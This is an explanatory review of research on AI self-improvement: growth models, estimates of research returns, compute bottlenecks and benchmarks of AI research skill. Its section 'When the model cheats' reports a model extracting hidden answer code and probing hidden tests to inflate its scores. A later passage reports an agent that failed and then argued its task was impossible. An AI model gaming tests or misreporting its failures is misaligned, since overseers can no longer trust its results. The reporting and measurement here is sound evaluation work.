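Cunningham and colleagues apply the same logic to the processes within AI training. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing for that process a thousandfold, the total falls by only about half. Other improvements have low ceilings. Code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect *growth spurts*, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts of training it is good at, then stalls until it becomes useful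 on the others. AI should help most where checking results takes few resources, as when it makes a finished model run faster, and least where checking takes many, as when it redesigns the model's basic architecture.

Eth and Davidson reply that researchers would move to the tasks AI couldn't do. Once AI handles 95% of the tasks, all the human researchers can work on the remaining 5%, which then get about twenty times as much human effort. This eases the bottleneck but doesn't remove it, since twenty times as many people on one task will not finish it twenty times as fast.

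The stronger reply is the finding in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The ten-step project shows how demanding this condition is. If AI does its steps instantly, the project can go at most ten times as fast when people still do 10% of the work, twenty times as fast when they do 5%, and a hundred times as fast when they do 1%. Each doubling of this maximum speed requires AI to take over half of the work people still do.

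This reply is mathematically sound, but it makes the outcome depend on whether AI can learn the last few tasks. These are most likely to be choosing what to study and recognising a promising result, which researchers often call taste. METR's finding that AI's judgement lags behind its other research skills suggests that it could take a while to learn these tasks. Growth models can't be used to estimate how long, because the rate at which AI takes over tasks is one of their inputs.

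### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues present the theory as a diagram in which each quantity is a point, and arrows connect it to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by 1%. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. In the simplest versions, where only software accumulates, acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of all the loops sum to more than 1. In that case, software that is 1% better produces new improvements more than 1% faster.

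Their baseline diagram has two loops. In one, existing software directly affects how hard the next improvement is to find. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. In the illustrative example with full automation, the direct loop has a strength of 1 − β, or 0.5, and the core loop has a strength of λ. Progress accelerates when λ is 0.6, which makes the total 1.1, and slows when λ is 0.4, which makes it 0.9. The single equation gives the same results, but a diagram makes it easier to add factors that the equation leaves out.

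One addition separates *narrow* capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities are part of the core loop, so the loop can speed up while AI's scope stays limited. Broad capabilities accelerate too only if algorithmic gains keep carrying over to them. In the example with a total of 1.1, suppose each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency also weakens this carry-over by 0.2%. The total for broad capabilities falls to 0.9, so they slow down while the algorithms accelerate.

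Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in software, mathematics and other fields where machines can check the answers. It might then spread to other fields. For instance, an AI system working only to raise its benchmark scores might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in almost every field.

The fuller model also adds a loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips and data. This loop can run through a whole economy or a single company, and it clearly already exists in companies. With the economic loops included, a × r no longer has to exceed 1 by itself. If a × r were 0.6, the economic loops would have to contribute at least another 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated how strong these loops are, and they expect the larger ones to work more slowly than the core loop. Political resistance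 could also weaken them. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition.

Davidson and colleagues also include both kinds of feedback, and in their model research in one industry raises the productivity of research in others. Their simple simulation, based on trends in AI, produces infinite growth within six years when software research is fully automated and 5% of everything else is. Trammell and Korinek put more weight on production in their review of the economics of full automation. They find that machines able to make more machines would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automated research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. The two results are compatible, since a modest amount of automation outside software could supply what software research lacks. But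 they suggest that explosive economic growth may not follow in a scenario where a laboratory is full of AI researchers and the rest of the economy is unchanged.

### How strong is the loop today?

To compare the theory with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

1. the returns to research, which are r;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
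3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

The second and third numbers multiplied together play the role of a.

They set r at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year. They take the third number from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With r at 1, acceleration sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, or roughly 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, Anthropic would be at the threshold.

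There is almost no direct evidence on the second number, so they estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a ninefold gain over those 16 points. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures people's productivity, which is only one part of research effort. Both problems suggest that the true number is below 9%.

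The estimate could also be too low, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity rose by only a quarter over the first eight points and then 3.2-fold over the last eight, the total would be fourfold, but the recent gains would be about 16% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the number to be increasing. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, since the survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

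The conclusion is also sensitive to r. One of the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7% per point, so the 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, r may be lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

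A second way to estimate the missing number uses spending. It treats the work of AI researchers as the number of copies a company runs multiplied by the capability of each copy. Older studies of the trade-off between running a better model and running a weaker one for longer imply that one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. On these figures, AI research would reach the threshold only if companies spent at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think companies still spend little on this compared with staff and experiments, but they found no published data on the share. It is one of the figures they ask AI companies to release, and publishing it would reveal nothing about a company's methods.

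Both routes suggest that the loop is probably below the threshold, but neither is precise enough to rule out that it is above. The loop could also be weaker than either route suggests if hardware is fixed and better algorithms help only on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capabilities stop improving once algorithms get ahead of the available compute.

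### Training time and other delays

All the growth models described so far assume that an improvement takes effect as soon as AI finds it. In practice, many improvements only take effect in the next AI model, and the main phase of training can occupy a large data centre for months. If each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, and that successor has to finish training before progress can continue, then progress can't be much faster than the training schedule allows.

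Eth and Davidson reply that some improvements need little or no retraining, such as better instructions or better tools for an existing model. Developers could also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training became thirty times as efficient, they could make each run a third as long and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long as the last, they would fit into eight months.

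Using gains to shorten training runs works only while runs can keep getting shorter, and those gains are then not available for improving the model. Eth and Davidson expect the need for training to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. In a separate analysis, Davidson estimated that training would make the period between full automation and superhuman AI up to three times as long. That seems reasonable for the early stages, but if testing, approving and installing a new model always takes at least a few weeks, capabilities cannot become infinite in finite time, because each generation depends on the one before it.

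*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the delay in its equations. It uses a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the number of people each patient infects. For AI, the number compares the extra research productivity from an improvement with the extra difficulty of making further progress. Only improvements that pass testing and become part of the next system count, so an AI adds little if nobody can evaluate its ideas, however good they are. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if the number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1. In the simple model, the number equals a × r.

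Longer delays between rounds of improvement limit the speed of growth above the threshold but don't change the threshold itself. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers and chips a company adds. Cutting the cycle to three months would raise the limit to about fivefold. More money and staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A steep rise in benchmark scores is therefore poor evidence that AI is driving its own progress, and slow progress doesn't prove that it isn't.

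Burtsev also lets difficulty rise as AI approaches the limits of current methods. In his simulations, capability runs from 0 (today's AI) to 1 (those limits), with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to match expert surveys. He then varies the *recursive gain*, which is how strongly better AI speeds up AI research, and keeps the delay at six months.

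| Recursive gain | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a gain of 3, it starts at 0.75, rises just above 1 and falls back below 1 well before AGI. Neither crossing produces a dramatic change, but AGI comes 11 years sooner. Burtsev picked the gains to produce clearly different patterns, and no measurements yet show which row is closest to reality. The table is useful mainly as a warning against expecting an abrupt change at the threshold. Feedback can matter a great deal below it, and a slight, temporary rise above it may not look like a takeoff.

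Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose there are two, and each improvement at one leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they reach 1.1. In one of his simulations, laboratories that share freely go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for secretive ones, even though he assumes that the open group puts 20% less effort into research. The numbers are again illustrative, but the mechanism matters for scenario authors who assume that an abrupt takeoff must leave one developer far ahead. A calculation based on a single company, like the one for Anthropic, could also miss part of the feedback.

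## Estimates of research returns from historical data

Growth models show why it matters whether r, the returns to software research, is above 1, but researchers estimate its value from historical data. The simplest method is to divide the yearly growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort over the same period. If efficiency grew by 20% a year while effort grew by 10%, r would be about 2.

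Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried this shortcut on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records from 2013 to 2024. They measured efficiency by converting each version's playing strength into the computing power it saves, estimating that a version rated about 100 points higher can match its predecessor with half the computing power. They measured effort by counting the tests that Stockfish's developers run each day to check proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so r is 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4.

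They then fitted the full growth equation to the same records and got a very different answer. The best fit gave λ (the exponent on research effort) as 0.39 and β (how fast ideas get harder to find) as 0.48, so r was about 0.83. The shortcut was wrong because it attributes all progress to growth in effort. Stockfish would still have improved if the number of daily tests had never changed, and the shortcut would then have given an infinite r. It is reliable only when efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for long enough to settle into a fixed relationship.

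Even the better estimate has a standard error of 0.15, too large to tell whether chess is above or below 1. Erdil and colleagues also could not correct for reverse causation, in which developers test more when improvements come easily. These problems remain even though chess is the field with the best data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, describes such frequent measurements of software progress as the exception.

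### From the whole economy to AI software

The best-known work of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Erdil and colleagues report that the paper put r for the American economy at about 0.32. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.4% a year, while research effort (spending divided by researchers' wages) grew by 5.2%. If AI software behaved like the economy as a whole, progress would keep slowing even with fully automated research.

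Erdil and colleagues refitted the data and got a similar value, about 0.25, but they doubt it means much. Productivity and research effort both climbed so smoothly that almost any two rising lines would have fitted as well. By the usual statistical standards, they couldn't rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity.

They also estimated r for four software fields. Progress in reinforcement learning here means that AI agents need less practice to learn a task. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints.

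| Field | Years | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but each row compares a single figure for progress over the whole period with the number of people who published papers on the subject. With so little data, Erdil and colleagues had to start from a deliberately wide assumed range for r (0.03 to 37) and narrow it using that one figure. They couldn't check whether the growth equation fits these fields.

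Only SAT solvers have an interval entirely above 1, and their doubling time is the least directly estimated. It comes from one paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, combined with the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

Eth and Davidson drew on evidence from several fields of computing to conclude that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which would put r above 1. This is the main support for their estimate of a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion. One of their examples shows how much r depends on the choice of measure. OpenAI found that the computing needed to run an image-recognition model of a given quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The computer vision estimate in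 the table uses a doubling time of nine months. With 15 months and the same growth in the number of authors, the shortcut would give an r of about 0.87 instead of 1.45.

Uncertain estimates like these can look firmer when other work uses them as inputs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets r to 1.25 by default based on Erdil and colleagues' results, though it allows roughly tenfold uncertainty in one of the exponents behind that value.

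### An estimate for language models

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for language models in two ways. When they counted research papers, their central estimate and its entire 90% interval were above 1. But a count of papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For instance, language models commonly use residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. The count also leaves out much of the daily work of training models, which is never published.

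Their other estimate uses OpenAI's staff and spending since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It goes as follows, with growth rates in natural logarithms, so that 1.1 a year means roughly a tripling:

1. Spending on compute grew at a rate of 1.3 a year (about 3.7-fold), and staff at 0.85 (about 2.3-fold).
2. Compute took up about 67% of the research budget and staff the other 33%. If the company divided its budget efficiently, these shares are the right weights for combining the two.
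3. Research effort therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year.
4. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year, so r is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or about 0.96.

The budget share is partly a guess, but at this stage it has little effect on r, which stays between 0.93 and 0.99 across the range that Ho and Whitfill consider likely (59% to 75%). The choice of whose effort to count matters more. OpenAI benefits from academic research, and academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own, so including them would lower the growth in effort and raise r. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, but this does not independently support 0.96 because both calculations assume that efficiency triples every year.

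### How fast algorithms improve

That assumption is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates of how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold reduction for pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.5-fold for all stages of training together, while Ho (2026) estimated tenfold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the reduction for pretraining depends on the size of the model. The last column of the table shows the value of r that each rate would imply if research effort tripled every year.

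| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho | All stages | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates differ partly because only some include the later stages of training. Developers have put a lot of work into those stages, so estimates that include them should be higher. But the two estimates that cover all stages still differ almost threefold.

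Another reason is that nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually infer it from the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, and companies have disclosed little about training compute since 2024. If a company used twice as much compute for its latest model as outsiders believe, its algorithms would look twice as efficient as they are.

The finding by Gundlach and colleagues matters most for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. If new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a laboratory that stopped adding chips would get less from each new idea than the historical record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers looked for algorithms that use a lot of compute because they had ever more of it. With a fixed supply, they or their AI systems might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories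 already do to some extent.

Better data may also account for some of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that it accounts for most of that progress. They think that filtering out poor training text was probably a one-time gain, but that AI could keep helping to produce data for later stages of training. So even an accurate figure for past progress would be a poor guide to the future unless researchers also knew where the progress came from.

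### Whether researchers can replace computing power

How much a fixed stock of chips would hold back AI researchers depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between research labour and experimental compute, written σ (sigma). σ is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and better thinking can largely make up for fewer experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits research progress.

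Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and a laboratory gets a hundred times as much labour with no more compute. If σ is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 1, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even infinite labour would only double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that when σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, software can grow explosively only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

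Even in the middle case, where σ is 1, an explosion requires a higher r. If compute makes up two thirds of research input, AI labour can supply at most one third, so r has to be above 3 for progress to speed up on fixed chips. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r by three before comparing them with the threshold of 1. All of them then fall below it, and the estimate from OpenAI's data drops from 0.96 to about 0.32.

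Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list for the four companies add up to only 25. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so how companies changed their mix of the two should show how easily one replaces the other. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes.

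They then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same history can support opposite answers about whether compute can replace research labour. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth over some years, and a company buys a thousand times as much of it per researcher. The company seems eager to replace labour with compute. But its largest models have also become a thousand times bigger, so each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Each experiment now costs a hundred times as much, and the company hasn't cut back at all, which suggests that it can't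 do without them.

Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small tests. Whitfill and Wu see a case for each. The first, which uses raw compute, has better data. But accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second result badly wrong. Their measure of labour also includes all employees, so a company that hired more salespeople would appear to be expanding its research.

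Eth and Davidson argue that the bottleneck will ease because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This works if experiments of a fixed size stay informative. Whitfill and Wu point out that the gain disappears if experiments have to keep up with the largest models, because the same algorithms also make those models more powerful. AI systems doing research could still get around the limit by becoming better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

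Later work has not resolved the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, leaves experiment compute out of its model and covers only the conditions under which AI can replace human thinking. The easiest remedy Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling both would help but doubling either alone would barely help, researchers and compute are complements.

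### Naam's five-to-tenfold gap

In September 2026 Naam argued that, on the best current data, AI's self-improvement loop would have to become roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

This gap is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found. Their threshold was a 15% rise in research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and their rough estimate was 9%, so the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. This comparison assumes that Naam's "strength" corresponds to their measure. The table keeps Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions, including an r of 1, and varies only how much AI raised research effort over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

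| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.7 times |
| 2-fold | 3.5 times |
| 1.6-fold | About 5 times |
| 1.3-fold | About 10 times |

A gap of five to ten times would mean that AI had raised research effort by only about 30% to 60%. That could be right, since the fourfold figure is probably too high. But Naam's range also depends on r. If r were 2 instead of 1, the gap would be half as large for the same rise in effort.

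Naam supports his view with records that AI companies have published of their own research. OpenAI's models needed human help, or failed, on 14% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. A chart of Claude's role in research at Anthropic shows it collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, but completing none of it autonomously. This is good evidence that self-improvement capacity is still limited, but weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because an assistant that fails or needs help on one in seven short tasks can still make a team much faster.

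Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He acknowledges he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic. He thinks Naam's case rests on many assumptions, and that AI will look godlike by 2040 with or without an intelligence explosion.

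### A workforce unlike any in the data

Economists built the growth equation for inputs and outputs that rise by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill warn that automated research could increase the inputs by orders of magnitude within a few years, a change far larger than any in the historical data.

The equation doesn't limit how much research can happen at once. With λ at 0.6, a millionfold increase in effort makes progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a doubling of efficiency that took six months would take about an hour. Many experiments take longer than that, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of software limits how much extra effort can achieve, but Ho and Whitfill note that this makes the equation harder to estimate.

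Historical data also provide little evidence about what happens when researchers become more intelligent rather than more numerous. Even an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would contribute almost nothing to AI research. If greater intelligence helps research far more than greater numbers do, estimates based on headcount could be too low. They could also be too high, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than the efficiency that r measures.

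Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data and would now learn more from experiments. A company could give its teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements each team finds. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. For the most advanced models, that test would need as much compute as training one, so only a few organisations could run it.

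## Tests of how well AI does AI research

Most experiments so far have been narrower than the ones Ho and Whitfill propose. Some test how much of a set task AI can do alone, which bears on self-improvement capacity. Others measure uplift, or how much faster people work with AI. Neither kind measures how fast the whole field progresses. Burtsev points out that research benchmarks measure parts of the feedback loop but can't show how much a better AI researcher speeds up later AI development.

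If AI completes a task without help, it can do at least that much under those conditions, but a failure doesn't show that the task is beyond AI, because a newer model or better tools might succeed. Researchers also tend to pick tasks that are easy to score, which are not a fair sample of research.

### Tasks a computer can score

In METR's RE-Bench, the 2024 test that the Centre for Future Generations used for its charts, AI agents and human experts work under time limits and a program scores the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many later tests of the same type. In PostTrainBench (2026), an agent has a fixed time to train a small language model to answer questions better. In MLS-Bench (2026), an agent must improve the method behind an existing machine-learning system, and a program compares the result with experts' results.

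Tests like these quickly become too easy. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems scored about 20% in 2024 and nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Benchmarks from late 2026 are closer to real research. *ARE-bench* (2026) uses researchers' own sessions and workspaces, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses open scientific problems.

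Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

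The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't mean real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison with earlier models and with people is more informative. In eleven months, Claude went from slightly behind what a skilled person achieves in a day to far ahead of it on a task with a fixed goal and quick feedback, although a person with several weeks might also get well past a fourfold speedup.

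Anthropic has also tested agents on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In one project, published in April 2026, agents had to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But their result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

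In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a broader test, covering ten kinds of misbehaviour that benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, got a score and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero unless it improved the model's results on all of them. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

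For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On each of the seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The scoring rule made this a serious handicap, since an idea that improved only four of the five benchmarks got zero. An agent could see the problem and try to fix it in the next round. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both preserved general abilities and scored above zero. The agents' result is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error with a standard deviation of two points,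 the highest score would be about five points too high.

Agents can still be useful without outperforming people on each attempt, because they can cost much less. One agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, so current agents may not need a person to tell them where to look when there is a good way to score results. Someone still has to supply that scoring method, which is a substantial part of the research. When agents worked to improve only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise.

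In the part of the study closest to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65%; the version Anthropic released scored 72%. Although the score covers only the ten chosen problems and the early version had already had some alignment training, Sonnet 5 did useful work on a more capable successor.

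### When the model cheats

An agent can sometimes raise an automatic score without doing the task. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts, so cheating probably had little effect on their results. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance.

Cheating had a very large effect when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

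| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR had few long tasks to begin with, and discarding the attempts left it without data for several of them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

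Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring useful work, because a company can't build on a result that only looks right. But the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating, so the standard method could understate its ability. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement is reasonable, but it means METR used the trend to interpret a test that should have been a check on the trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

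### Research questions without a score

Much AI research has no numerical score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of work with *shadow evaluations*. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then had each paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't find the authors' results online, and the graders had spent months on the same question. Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has shifted away from what the model was built for.

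Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and additional money for chips. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Apart from asking for clearer writing at the end, the people running the test helped only with logistics, such as a software bug and a one-day extension. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

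The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the tests failed, and settled for something less ambitious. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other tried a few times to build a detector, failed, and then argued that no such detector could exist.

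Other AI systems also reviewed the agents' drafts and found many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers were judging quality or would have rejected almost anything.

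Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The original teams had worked for months, and no human team was given the same six days to produce a paper, so people might have failed too. Some of the study's lead researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclosed this and released the reviews and most of the records so others could check their interpretation. They also repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The model used more realistic data and spent its whole budget in just over two days, but it too made no novel contribution.

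### Engineering skill and research judgement

Claude Opus 4.8 outscored human researchers in Chen and colleagues' test but failed in Kirgis's, so the difference must lie in the tasks. Chen's agents got a score after each short training run, so they could quickly tell good ideas from bad. Kirgis's agents had to work out whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small. Over six days, each of these decisions depends on earlier ones, so a mistake on the first day can waste the other five. Chen and colleagues expect their method to progress more slowly on misbehaviour that appears only during days of work, because each attempt would take much longer to evaluate.

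*Engineering skill* is the ability to carry out a plan by writing the code, running the experiment and fixing what breaks. *Research judgement* is the ability to choose a worthwhile question, decide what evidence would settle it, and recognise when an approach has failed. Current AI is strong at engineering but much weaker at research judgement. The agents started with good ideas but were bad at deciding what to do when those ideas ran into trouble, so having ideas doesn't seem to be the main problem. METR later found a similar weakness when models had to design AI evaluations.

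It is less clear how much this weakness slows AI development. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If that's right, an AI system that can't write a good conference paper could still do most of the work of building its successor. Kirgis and colleagues concede they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. But even in incremental work, people have to choose which experiments to run, and they have more to choose from when experiments are cheaper.

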